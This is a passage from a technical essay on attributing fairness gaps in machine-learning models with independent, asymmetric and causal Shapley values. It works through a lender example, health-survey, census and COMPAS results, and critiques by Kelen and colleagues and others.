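The calculations also take longer. On a simulated graph with 100 features and 200 arrows, DAG-SHAP took 57.5 seconds to process 128 sampled orderings on 128 parallel threads. Dividing a gap requires credits for many people in each group.

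The number of paths also grows quickly. If A affects every feature and each feature affects all later ones, n features produce 2ⁿ − 1 paths, because any non-empty selection of features forms a path in causal order. Ten features give 1,023 paths and twenty give more than a million. That is too many for an auditor to read, so the auditor has to group them. Pan and colleagues suggest adding up the credit for paths that end in the same feature. For an additive model, this gives the independent Shapley values again.

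## What happened to the credit in real data

In the lender example, switching from independent to distal asymmetric values moved credit for 0.08 of the 0.24 gap from savings to the job. Pan and colleagues made the same switch on data from a US health survey, where it moved a smaller share of the credit and the top feature stayed the same. Such direct comparisons are rare. Frye and colleagues' census experiment, for example, used both methods but divided the model's accuracy, not the gap.

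### Survival in a health survey

The survey covers 14,704 people, with 20 features from demographic questions and laboratory tests. The model predicts whether each person will survive for 15 years. Race is the sensitive attribute, with A = 1 for white people and A = 0 for everyone else. A positive credit therefore means a feature raises white people's predicted survival relative to everyone else's. A credit of 0.01 is one percentage point.

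| Feature group | Independent | Asymmetric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic status (poverty index, food programme) | 0.0318 | 0.0355 | +0.0037 |
| Blood pressure | 0.0141 | 0.0129 | −0.0012 |
| Serum magnesium | 0.0076 | 0.0079 | +0.0003 |
| Blood protein | 0.0064 | 0.0075 | +0.0011 |
| Sedimentation rate | 0.0099 | 0.0061 | −0.0038 |
| White and red blood cells | −0.0077 | −0.0082 | −0.0005 |

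The food programme feature records whether a person qualifies for food aid. Sedimentation rate is how fast red blood cells sink in a test tube, and doctors use it as a sign of inflammation.

Economic status gains almost exactly as much credit as sedimentation rate loses. Sedimentation rate loses more than a third of its credit and drops from third to fifth. Economic status ranks first in both columns, with more than twice the credit of blood pressure. The six credits add up to 0.0621 in the independent column and 0.0617 in the asymmetric one, and economic status accounts for 51% of the first total and 58% of the second.

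A health official looking for the largest contributor would choose economic status with either method. But a researcher deciding which laboratory measure to study after blood pressure would choose sedimentation rate based on the independent values and serum magnesium based on the asymmetric values.

### Checking the credits against the paths

Pan and colleagues also ran their path method, FACTS, on the survey. They list seven top paths and each one's contribution to the gap and to accuracy, which they measure as the average probability the model gives to the true outcome.

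| Path from race to prediction | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic status | 0.0324 | 0.0039 |
| Blood pressure | 0.0126 | 0.0009 |
| Serum magnesium | 0.0081 | 0.0006 |
| Blood protein | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |
| Sedimentation rate | 0.0060 | 0.0006 |
| Economic status → sedimentation rate | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |
| White and red blood cells | −0.0082 | Below 0.0001 |

Only one of these paths passes through two feature groups, so it is the only one credited differently under the two groupings. Grouping by the first feature adds its 0.0031 to economic status, for a total of 0.0324 + 0.0031 = 0.0355. Grouping by the last feature adds it to sedimentation rate, for a total of 0.0060 + 0.0031 = 0.0091. As in the lender example, the last-feature totals should resemble the independent values, and the first-feature totals should resemble the asymmetric ones. The next table shows both comparisons.

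| Feature group | Paths by last feature | Independent | Paths by first feature | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic status | 0.0324 | 0.0318 | 0.0355 | 0.0355 |
| Blood pressure | 0.0126 | 0.0141 | 0.0126 | 0.0129 |
| Serum magnesium | 0.0081 | 0.0076 | 0.0081 | 0.0079 |
| Blood protein | 0.0077 | 0.0064 | 0.0077 | 0.0075 |
| Sedimentation rate | 0.0091 | 0.0099 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 |
| Blood cells | −0.0082 | −0.0077 | −0.0082 | −0.0082 |

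The asymmetric credits match their path totals to within 0.0003, and the independent credits match theirs to within 0.0015. Both groupings put sedimentation rate in the same place as the corresponding Shapley values do. Most of the credit that moved between economic status and sedimentation rate therefore corresponds to a single path, through which poverty is assumed to affect inflammation.

The looser match for the independent values is unsurprising, because the match is exact only for additive models. Pan and colleagues used neural networks and XGBoost models, which can contain interactions.

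### Does the independent value underestimate economic status?

Pan and colleagues conclude that independent Shapley values underestimate the impact of economic status. This is true if "impact" includes the effect of economic status on sedimentation rate. The independent credit is about 10% lower than the asymmetric credit of 0.0355.

That claim is false if it is about how much the model's direct use of the poverty index and the food programme feature contributes to the gap. FACTS estimates that contribution at 0.0324, close to the independent value of 0.0318. By that measure, the asymmetric value is an overestimate. The survey has no known correct division of the credit, so it cannot show which quantity an explanation should report.

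Giving this credit to economic status also assumes that economic status affects sedimentation rate and not the reverse. Pan and colleagues took their causal graph for the survey from earlier work. If poor health made people poorer, some of the credit that the asymmetric method moved to economic status would belong to sedimentation rate.

They object that asymmetric values mix up the effects that economic status has through different paths. The objection seems fair, since a reader can't tell from 0.0355 alone that about nine tenths of it comes from the direct path.

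### How reliable the differences are

The published credits are averages over five random splits of the data, reported without error bars. Pan and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled orderings. That may be enough if a feature's contribution varies little between orderings, but the paper does not report that variation. In an additive model, sampling orderings can add error to conditional asymmetric values but not to independent ones.

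The credit for blood pressure and blood protein changes by about 0.001 each, and none of the seven paths accounts for these changes. If they are errors, they give a rough idea of the uncertainty, and the 0.0037 gained by economic status is probably real because it is more than three times as large. The new ranking is less certain, because sedimentation rate falls behind blood protein by only 0.0014.

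These smaller changes need not be errors, however. The paper describes both the marginal and the conditional value function but does not specify which one produced the asymmetric column. If it was the conditional one, as in Frye and colleagues' work, the comparison changed both the value function and the ordering. Features that are correlated through race could then exchange credit even if neither causes the other. A column for conditional values with equal weights would separate the two changes, but the paper does not include one.

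With the marginal value function, only interactions could have moved credit between economic status and sedimentation rate, and it would be a coincidence for them to match the path so well. The conditional function explains that transfer more naturally. But it should also give economic status some credit for what that status reveals about race, and hence about the other features, as it did for the job when group 1 inherited more. The 0.0355 shows no sign of this credit, though the effect may be small in this survey, or other errors may have cancelled it. A value function based on interventions would exclude this credit and would also fit the figures. Someone repeating the analysis would need to check the source code, which the paper links to, and find out whether the survey figures come from the neural network or the XGBoost model, since the paper doesn't say.

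The type of model may matter for another reason. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, found several cases in which asymmetric values give counter-intuitive and arguably wrong attributions. They also showed that the values have desirable properties for additive models, but a neural network need not be additive. They do not recommend a particular way to divide a fairness gap.

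### Paths in census and court records

Pan and colleagues published path contributions, but no independent or asymmetric values, for the Adult census data and the COMPAS court records. In the census data, a positive contribution raises men's predicted chance of a high income relative to women's. In the court records, it raises white defendants' predicted chance of not reoffending relative to other defendants'.

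| Data | Path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Marital status | 0.116 | 0.034 |
| Adult | Working hours | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Adult | Marital status → education | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Adult | Marital status → working hours | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Adult | Relationship | −0.013 | Below 0.001 |
| Adult | Marital status → relationship | −0.031 | Below 0.001 |
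| COMPAS | Age | 0.109 | 0.010 |
| COMPAS | Prior crimes | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | Juvenile record → prior crimes | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| COMPAS | Age → juvenile record → prior crimes | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Age → juvenile record | 0.005 | Below 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Age → prior crimes | −0.017 | Below 0.001 |

Race does not change anyone's age, so the COMPAS paths that begin with age measure an association. The graph leaves the connection between race and age undirected.

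The totals below come from regrouping the published paths for this comparison. They indicate how independent and distal asymmetric values would probably differ, but they are not Shapley values from the original study.

| Data | Feature | Paths by last feature | Paths by first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Marital status | 0.116 | 0.106 |
| Adult | Working hours | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Adult | Education | 0.011 | 0 |
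| Adult | Relationship | −0.044 | −0.013 |
| COMPAS | Age | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| COMPAS | Prior crimes | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS | Juvenile record | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Marital status is the largest contributor to the census gap in both groupings, but it gets less credit when the paths are grouped by their first feature, whereas economic status in the survey got more. Marital status gains 0.011 from education and 0.010 from working hours but loses 0.031 from relationship, a net loss of 0.010. Age in the court records also loses credit because its path through prior crimes narrows the gap.

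Independent values give an early cause less credit than the distal values do if its downstream effects widen the gap on balance, and more if those effects narrow it. So even judged by an early cause's total influence, independent values do not always give it too little credit.

The juvenile record's credit changes the most in relative terms, more than tripling from 0.005 to 0.017. Most of its contribution reaches the prediction through the number of prior crimes, so someone who looked only at the last-feature totals might dismiss the juvenile record as unimportant.

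These differences are small compared with the errors in FACTS's totals. On the census data, an error of 10% would be about 0.012, more than the change in credit for marital status. The list also leaves out smaller paths, which could shift the totals further.

### A study that gives marital status the opposite sign

In the census study by Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, marital status counts against men. Their classifier averages the probabilities from five models and uses four features: age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status.

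They divided the gap in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with high incomes whom the classifier correctly identifies. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same for both groups, whereas demographic parity compares predictions for everyone, whatever they earn.

The method has two stages. The first treats men and women as the players. The value of a group, v, is its true positive rate divided by 0.5, the rate expected from random guessing, and the value of the empty set is 0. The Shapley value for men is

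½ × [v(both) + v(men) − v(women)],

and the one for women swaps the last two terms. Subtracting women's value from men's leaves v(men) − v(women), which is twice the gap in true positive rates. The values are 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women, a difference of 0.482. The classifier therefore finds high-earning men about 24 percentage points more often than high-earning women, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 28 points.

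The second stage treats the features as the players. It trains a classifier on each set of features, repeats the first stage, and uses Shapley values to divide each group's value among the features. A feature's share of the gap is its contribution for men minus its contribution for women.

| Feature | Men | Women | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 |
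| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 |
| Working hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 |

Halving the differences puts them on the scale of true positive rates. On that scale, marital status narrows the gap by about 15 percentage points, while age widens it by about 21 and working hours by about 14.

#### The significance test

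To test whether a feature contributes equally to both groups, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues calculate

Z = (C₁ − C₂) / √[Var(C₁) + Var(C₂) − 2 Cov(C₁, C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are the feature's contributions for men and women. The covariance is needed because both contributions use the results for both groups. A value of Z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The published intervals imply a Z of about −4.0 for marital status and 1.3 for education.

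They repeat the test with four other rules for dividing a payoff and accept a result if at least three of the five rules agree. Marital status passes with four. The exception is the Solidarity value, which spreads credit more evenly and gives marital status −0.019, with an interval from −0.059 to 0.021. However, the five results are not independent, because one of the rules, the Consensus value, is the average of the Shapley value and another rule, Equal Surplus. All five also treat the features symmetrically, so their agreement doesn't show how a causal order would change the credit.

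The test took about eight minutes for all five rules. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the credits on 1,000 resampled test sets, took 78 to 99 minutes per rule. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues report that the two approaches lead to the same conclusions about significance, but in their figures the approaches disagree for education. Education's bootstrap interval runs from 0.012 to 0.125 under the Shapley value and is entirely negative under Equal Surplus, so it excludes zero in both cases. Both approaches treat the trained classifiers as fixed, so neither measures how much the credits would change with new training data.

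As a check, they adjusted the classifier's decisions to equalise error rates between men and women. The first-stage difference fell from 0.482 to 0.047, and neither the remaining gap nor any feature's share of it was significant.

#### Why the sign can change

Both studies subtract women's results from men's, so the opposite signs do not come from reversing the groups. The choice of gap could be enough to produce them. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women are married, and a classifier predicts a high income for married people only. The gap in favourable predictions is +0.30, and marital status gets all the credit because it is the only feature. Suppose also that among people who actually have high incomes, 80% of the men and 90% of the women are married. The gap in true positive rates is then −0.10, which is also credited entirely to marital status, so by this measure the same feature favours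 women.

The studies also use different value functions. Pan and colleagues keep one trained model and change what passes along each path, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues train a new classifier whenever they remove a feature, so the remaining features can partly substitute for it. The features differ too. Relationship, which overlaps heavily with marital status and has a negative contribution in the path analysis, is not among the four features in the 2026 study.

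Setting the value of the empty set to 0 cannot explain the reversal. It changes the contributions for men and women by the same amount, so the change cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Equal Surplus gives each feature its value alone, plus or minus an amount that is the same for all features. Age gets 0.817 and marital status −0.402, so the gap in true positive rates must be about 61 percentage points more favourable to men when the classifier uses only age than when it uses only marital status. Either age alone identifies high-earning men far better than high-earning women, or marital status alone does the reverse. The true positive rates of these two single-feature classifiers would show which, and whether marital status's negative value reflects the census data or the way the classifier handles them.

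## How far the answer depends on the causal order

A distal ordering attributes the lender's whole gap of 0.24 to the job only if jobs lead to savings. If savings lead to jobs, savings enter first and each feature is assigned 0.12. Reversing the causal direction therefore shifts half of the gap from one feature to the other, even though the model and the applicants are the same. Independent values stay at 0.16 and 0.08 because the order does not affect them in an additive model.

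An auditor can work out how much is at stake before anyone settles the direction. In a linear model with two features, moving the job from first place to last lowers its credit by

β₂α₁d₁ + β₁α₂d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the groups' averages for the job and for savings. α₁ is the amount by which expected savings rise with a job, and α₂ is the amount by which the expected job rises with savings. For the lender, this gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12. The formula assumes straight-line relationships between the features, which always holds for two yes-or-no features.

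If the features are uncorrelated, both α₁ and α₂ are zero and the order makes no difference. This holds only for additive models. Heskes and colleagues point out that in a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1, adding an arrow of zero strength moves all the credit to the second feature. They consider asymmetric values better suited to cases with a clear order in time, and symmetric causal Shapley values less sensitive to mistakes in the graph. In the lender's case, reversing the arrow lowers the job's causal Shapley value from 0.20 to 0.14, half as much as it lowers the job's asymmetric value.

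### What the records can settle

The lender's records contain some evidence about the arrow's direction. Among people with the same job status, the two groups are equally likely to have savings, as we would expect if the group affects savings only through jobs. If savings came first, the group would have to affect both savings and jobs, with strengths that happened to cancel exactly among people with the same job status. Pan and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assuming "faithfulness", meaning that features are independent only when the graph requires it.

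The evidence disappears if group 1 also inherits more, as in the earlier variant with a gap of 0.32. The records then look like this:

| | Job and savings | Job only | Savings only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 59.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Group 0 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 59.5% |

The job gets 0.253 if it enters first and 0.067 if it enters second. Which comes first cannot be learned from these records, because swapping the labels "job" and "savings" would leave every number in the table unchanged. The order has to come from outside the data. An analyst who does not know it can average over both orders, which gives each feature 0.16.

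### When neither feature causes the other

Now suppose that the group affects both jobs and savings, but jobs and savings don't affect each other. Each is present for 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. The model is still f = 0.1 + 0.4·X₁ + 0.4·X₂, so the gap is 0.32 and the independent Shapley values are 0.16 each.

An analyst who wrongly believes that jobs lead to savings will put the job first. Of the people with a job, 70% belong to group 1, so the proportion with savings is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Among people without a job, it is 0.42. Learning that someone has a job therefore raises the expected prediction by 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.232, and learning that they don't lowers it by the same amount. The job's share of the gap is 0.232 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.1856, which leaves 0.1344 for savings.

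The job gains 0.0256 because it helps to predict the group and the group predicts savings, although giving people jobs would not change their savings.

| How the features are related | Independent (job, savings) | Job first | Savings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group → job → savings | 0.16, 0.08 | 0.24, 0 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| As above, and group → savings | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.253, 0.067 | 0.067, 0.253 |
| Group → job, group → savings | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.1856, 0.1344 | 0.1344, 0.1856 |

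A value function based on interventions removes the error, because setting someone's job leaves their expected savings at 0.5. Each feature then gets 0.16 in either order. But the analyst has to know that the group causes the correlation. If they leave the group out of the graph and draw an arrow from jobs to savings, the interventional function treats the whole correlation as an effect of jobs, and the job gets 0.1856 again. In the *shapr* package of Jullum and colleagues, the right choice would be to put the job and savings in one tier and mark that tier as having a hidden common cause.

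This example supports a complaint by a reviewer of Frye and colleagues' paper, who could not see why or when restricting the orderings brings causality into the explanation. The reviewer found the argument mainly intuitive and was not satisfied by the reply that three of the four axioms still hold. A causal order determines which feature gets credit for a correlation, whether or not the correlation is causal.

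### When the later feature gets more

Even with the correct order, the root cause may get little credit. Kelen and colleagues study this problem with mobile phone networks in mind. A base station's settings affect load and interference, which affect radio signal quality and, through it, the user's experience. An engineer looking for the root cause of slow downloads would put the settings first in the order and expect them to get credit for all their effects.

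Averaged over everyone, a feature's conditional credits cancel to zero, so Kelen and colleagues measure how much of the variance of a target T each feature explains. By itself, a feature X explains

L(X) = Var(T) − Var(T − E[T | X]).

For two features, the interaction is

W(X; Y) = L(X, Y) − L(X) − L(Y),

the difference between what they explain together and the sum of what they explain separately. If X enters first, it gets L(X), and Y gets L(Y) + W(X; Y).

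When the features overlap, W is negative and the later feature loses credit. In the lender's original example, the predictions have a variance of 0.12, and the job and savings would each explain 0.09 alone. W is −0.06, so the job gets 0.09 by entering first and savings get 0.03, as intended in a distal ordering.

But W can also be positive, and then the later feature gets more than it would alone. Kelen and colleagues give three examples:

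- T depends on two features together but is independent of each one separately. The second feature to enter gets all the credit.
- T = (2X₁ + 2X₂)², where the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The variance of T is 128, of which each squared term contributes 32 and the product term 64. The first feature gets 32 and the second gets 96, although they play identical roles.
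- T = X₁X₂, with the same features. The second feature again gets everything.

The features in the last two examples do not affect each other, which is arguably a reason not to impose an order on them. Kelen and colleagues therefore also give an example in which X₁ causes X₂. Let X₂ = X₁ + 2Y, where Y is independent noise, and let T = (X₁ + X₂)². Then T = (2X₁ + 2Y)², so the root cause X₁ gets a quarter of the credit and its effect X₂ gets three quarters. They conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for finding root causes.

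#### The remedy: additive models

Kelen and colleagues propose using asymmetric values with generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. They prove two theorems about the best additive predictor of T. If two features are independent, the variance they explain together equals the sum of the variances they explain separately, so their order does not matter. In the example with the squared sum, each feature gets 32, and the remaining 64 counts as an interaction assigned to neither.

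The other theorem covers correlated features. If the best additive predictor is F(X) + G(Y), then

W(X; Y) ≤ −2 Cov(F(X), G(Y)).

When the two parts of the predictor tend to rise and fall together, W must be negative, and the earlier feature gains as intended. This holds for the lender's model, where the covariance is 0.02 and W is −0.06.

If the two parts move in opposite directions, the guarantee fails. Suppose A and B are independent, with variance 1, and

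X₁ = 0.1A + B, X₂ = 0.1A − B, T = A.

X₁ and X₂ are each almost entirely noise, and each alone explains about 1% of the variance of T. Adding them cancels the noise, so 5X₁ + 5X₂ equals T exactly. The feature that comes second in the causal order therefore gets about 99% of the credit, even though the model is linear. Kelen and colleagues consider this example unnatural and found nothing like it in their data.

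They did find many positive interactions. In records from 2,215 US communities, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variance in violent crime, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.22%. Together they explain 22.70%, more than the sum of their separate shares, even though their correlation is 0.79 and they might be expected to explain much of the same variance. Whichever feature enters second therefore gets at least 60% more credit than it would alone. With additive models, the two explain 10.83% together, and the second feature gets less credit than it would alone.

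Additive models can be much less accurate than unrestricted ones. For air pollution in five Chinese cities, they left 83% of the variance unexplained, compared with 63% for unrestricted models. For the crime data, the figures were 41% and 38%. If a lender already uses a model with interactions, an auditor who fits an additive replacement gets credits for the replacement, which can only approximate those for the lender's model.

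The largest test used 19 million records from a mobile network, with 78 features in ten groups and a causal graph drawn up with help from domain experts. Interactions between the groups accounted for only 2.80 of the 52.07 units of variance that the features explained. Kelen and colleagues take the small difference between additive and unrestricted models as a sign that the causal order is correct and that there are no hidden common causes. This seems too strong, because a lack of interactions cannot confirm the direction of an arrow. The lender's model has no interactions whichever way the arrow between jobs and savings points.

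#### What a defender can reply

Kelen and colleagues divide variance rather than a gap between groups, and one of their concerns does not apply to the gap. If group affects savings only through job status, then job status receives credit for the whole gap when it enters first, however strongly the model's features interact. Among people with the same job status, savings are unrelated to group, so the credits for savings average to zero in both groups.

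The problem can return if the group also affects savings in other ways. Suppose everyone in group 1 has either a job or savings but not both, everyone in group 0 has both or neither, and the two combinations in each group are equally common. A model that predicts 1 for people with exactly one of the two and 0 for everyone else has a gap of 1. The expected prediction given only the job is 1/2, so the job, which enters first, gets 0 and savings get the whole gap. Independent Shapley values would give each feature 1/2.

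The best defence of asymmetric values is that each credit still correctly measures how the gap changes when the feature is added. In this example, job status alone produces no gap. Kelen and colleagues say that an interaction belongs to the features jointly and cannot be cleanly attributed to any one of them, so equal weights do not identify a single responsible feature either. They also conclude that asymmetric values generally perform well, and call them highly effective when the causal relationships are known and the problematic cases are absent.

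A defender can add that declining to choose an order can itself involve a causal assumption. Heskes and colleagues prove that independent (marginal) Shapley values equal the causal Shapley values for a graph in which hidden common causes produce every correlation between the features. Anyone who reads independent values as effects in the world, rather than only as a description of the model, therefore assumes that no feature influences another.

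This defence works for readers who know that credit measures added information, but it does not help an engineer who ranks the features by credit and repairs the top one.

### When the features are effects of the outcome

The lender's features cause the outcome, but many models predict a hidden condition from its symptoms. *cc-Shapley* uses the example of a blood test for diabetes that some patients take after eating breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. If two patients have the same high reading, the one who ate more is less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast partly explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values with equal weights therefore treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes.

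Asymmetric Shapley values work well in this example. Breakfast comes before glucose in the causal order and doesn't help predict diabetes by itself, so its value is zero. Glucose gets credit for the information it adds about diabetes once breakfast is known.

The difficulty arises with intermediate features. *cc-Shapley* compares two chains, using a version of asymmetric values that explains the true outcome Y instead of the model's prediction:

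X → M → Y and Y → M → X.

In the chain that ends with Y, X enters first and gets E[Y | X] − E[Y], which is generally not zero. In the chain that starts with Y, M enters first and X gets E[Y | X, M] − E[Y | M], which is always zero because X carries no information about Y beyond what M provides. X can therefore get no credit in the second chain even if it predicts Y as well there as in the first.

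The same thing happens when explaining a gap. In the earlier example of a disease that causes inflammation and then fever, if the groups differed only in how common the disease was, inflammation would get the whole gap in predicted risk, even if the model used only fever. A reader who takes high credit to mean that a feature comes early in the history of the outcome would wrongly conclude that inflammation came before the disease. Lending models often mix causes and symptoms of the outcome, because income may affect someone's ability to repay, while late payments are a symptom of trouble repaying.

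The method in *cc-Shapley* avoids the inconsistency by intervening on the other features while only observing the feature being assessed. But its credits generally do not add up to a fixed total, so it cannot replace asymmetric values for dividing a gap. It also requires a known causal graph.

### Where causal orders come from

In published work, the causal order often comes from earlier studies. Pan and colleagues took their graphs for the census data and the health survey from previous papers. Reusing graphs makes results easier to compare, but several studies can then share the same mistake.

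Pan and colleagues applied the PC algorithm to the COMPAS court records. The algorithm removes the link between two features if they become independent once others are known, then directs the remaining links where the pattern of independence allows. Different graphs can imply the same pattern, so some links may stay undirected. Pan and colleagues used domain knowledge to restrict and correct some directions. Four of the six paths they list start from race and pass through age. The association between race and age may reflect the ages of different populations, or whom the police arrest and so who enters the records.

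Frye and colleagues note that such discovery algorithms vary widely in performance. For their census experiment they used a rough split, placing age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include education and marital status, without ordering the features within either set. This still leaves 967,680 of the 479 million possible orderings.

A rough split avoids the most obvious errors, such as treating education as a cause of age. It does not prevent the error in the example with separate effects. If people from different countries differ in both race and education, race can get credit for predicting education in orderings where it enters before native country, even if race has no effect on education in these data.

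Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would "negate the benefits" of their method, and advise users to have a domain expert verify any relationship before including it. They see this as a responsibility that comes with the method's flexibility, not as a flaw. But experts can verify some relationships much more easily than others. Age clearly precedes education, but it is less certain that poverty leads to inflammation in the health survey.

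The credits add up to the gap under every causal order, so an auditor can't detect a wrong order from the output. An auditor who is unsure which way a causal arrow points can calculate the credits for both directions and report the range. In the lender example, the range for job would be 0.12 to 0.24.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

Most of the graphs in this debate start with an arrow from race or sex to the other features, and some researchers object to that arrow on principle. Paul Holland argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be changed for the same person, which excludes fixed attributes such as race and sex. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue instead in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so it makes no sense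 to draw sex as a separate trait that produces them.

Judea Pearl disagrees in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or Is It the Soda?* (2018), arguing that factors nobody can manipulate still have consequences, and that a causal model can define their effects even if nobody can carry out the intervention. This answers Holland's objection better than it answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's, because his argument still assumes that the attribute and its effects are separate.

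The dispute affects how people describe the credits more than the credits themselves. Independent values can be computed without an arrow from the group to any other variable. Asymmetric values that leave the group off the list of features require only the order of the features, so job gets a credit of 0.24 in the lender example whether or not the group counts as a cause. Someone who rejects an arrow from the group cannot accept that sex or race caused the difference in jobs. They could still say that the groups differ in jobs, perhaps because of how employers treat them, and that this difference accounts for the gap in predictions.

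The dispute affects path methods and the interventional correction for separate effects more, because both rely on a causal account of how the group relates to the features. An analyst who rejects the group as a cause could replace it with something more specific, such as discrimination in hiring or unequal schooling. These are easier to defend as causes, but the lender's records are unlikely to contain them.

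## Whether the credit shows how to close the gap

A lender that has divided its gap among the features will usually want to reduce it. Each method's credits predict the effect of a different action, so whether they help depends on the change the lender is considering. In the original example, the gap is 0.24, jobs lead to savings, and the model is f = 0.1 + 0.4·X₁ + 0.4·X₂.

The lender could keep this model and enter the average, 0.5, in place of every applicant's savings. The model then becomes 0.3 + 0.4·X₁, and the gap falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This removes 0.08, which is the independent credit for savings. Doing the same with the job removes 0.16.

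A government could instead help people in group 0 into permanent jobs until both groups had them equally often. This would also equalise savings and close the whole gap, as the job's distal credit of 0.24 suggests, but only if jobs affect savings. If savings affected jobs, the same programme would leave the difference in savings unchanged and reduce the gap by only 0.16. The distal credit of 0 for savings means that equalising savings adds nothing once jobs are equal, but a programme that equalised savings alone would still reduce the gap by 0.08.

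The lender's third option is to drop one feature and train a new model on the other. If f is the best possible prediction from both features, the new model gives each applicant the average of f among people who have the same value of the remaining feature. As before, scores based on the job alone have a gap of 0.24, so dropping savings removes none of the gap. The new model gives the job more weight because the job is also evidence of savings. Scores based on savings alone have a gap of 0.12, so dropping the job removes half of the original gap.

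| Action | Removed by acting on the job | Removed by acting on savings |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the average in the existing model | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Equalise the feature between the groups and let its effects follow | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Drop the feature and retrain | 0.12 | 0 |

Dropping a feature removes from the gap exactly the credit that feature would get by entering last with the conditional value function. Only one feature can enter last, so no single ordering predicts both effects. The distal ordering correctly predicts the effect of dropping savings but predicts twice the actual effect of dropping the job. The effects in the last row add up to only half the gap, although dropping both features would close it. Shapley values always add up to the whole gap, so no version of them could match that row.

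Dropping savings would also lose a quarter of the variance of the lender's predictions, because the job alone explains only three quarters of it, and the entire gap would remain.

Even the match between independent credits and the first action is guaranteed only for additive models. In the earlier variant, f = 0.1 + 0.8·X₁·X₂, the gap is 0.36, and only 10% of group 0 have permanent jobs. Entering the average for savings removes 0.144 of the gap, but the independent credit for savings is 0.12.

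### Dropping the sensitive attribute

US lenders already leave race and gender out of their models to comply with fair-lending law. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US fintech platform and point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that such models can still favour some groups.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how this happens with a hypothetical set of loans. Clerks who discriminate set the interest rate at

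rate = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z stands for race, with a positive value for white applicants. Salary is unrelated to race, but the wealth of the applicant's zip code, x₂, has a correlation of r with it. If a linear model learns from these decisions without seeing race, it arrives at

rate = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂.

The clerks never looked at the zip code, but the model uses it. If race and zip code each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the groups differ r times as much on zip code as on race, so the remaining gap is r² times the original. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 25% of the gap, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 81%.

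Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while preserving the influence of the other features. In their example, this means training the model with race and then replacing race with its average, which is the first of the lender's actions. The rate becomes β₀ − x₁ and the gap disappears, but only because salary is unrelated to race.

To test what happens when a model stops using the sensitive attribute, Begley and colleagues retrained their census model with a penalty on any influence of sex on the output. Other researchers had used this technique to show how easily a developer can hide such influence. The independent credit for sex fell to zero, which was correct because the new model did not respond to sex. But the two models predicted the same outcome for more than 98% of the people in the test data, and the gap fell by only about 5%, from 0.193 to 0.184. The credit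 that sex had lost went to marital status and relationship.

A developer can therefore move credit almost at will between features that carry similar information. This does not change the total, because the credits must add up to the gap, and the gap changes only if the predictions do. Begley and colleagues present this as an advantage of dividing up the gap rather than accuracy. The advantage is limited, because anyone can calculate the total without Shapley values by comparing the two groups' average predictions.

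The conditional value function would protect the individual shares better, because two models that give every real person the same prediction also give every feature the same conditional credit. Their marginal credits, which Begley and colleagues used, can still differ, because the models may give different predictions for invented combinations of features. With asymmetric values, the credit for sex would probably have changed little, provided that the predicted probabilities were as similar as the predicted outcomes. For the same reason, asymmetric values cannot confirm that a lender has stopped using sex, which a regulator sometimes needs to check.

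### Checking one feature at a time

After changing a model, an auditor might test whether it is fair by checking that the groups' credits match for every feature. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proves that the credits can all match when the model violates demographic parity, and can differ when the model satisfies it. Demographic parity here requires the groups to have the same distribution of predictions, not just the same average.

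The coin-flip model X₁ − X₂ proves one direction. Each feature's credits have the same distribution in both groups, but the predictions do not.

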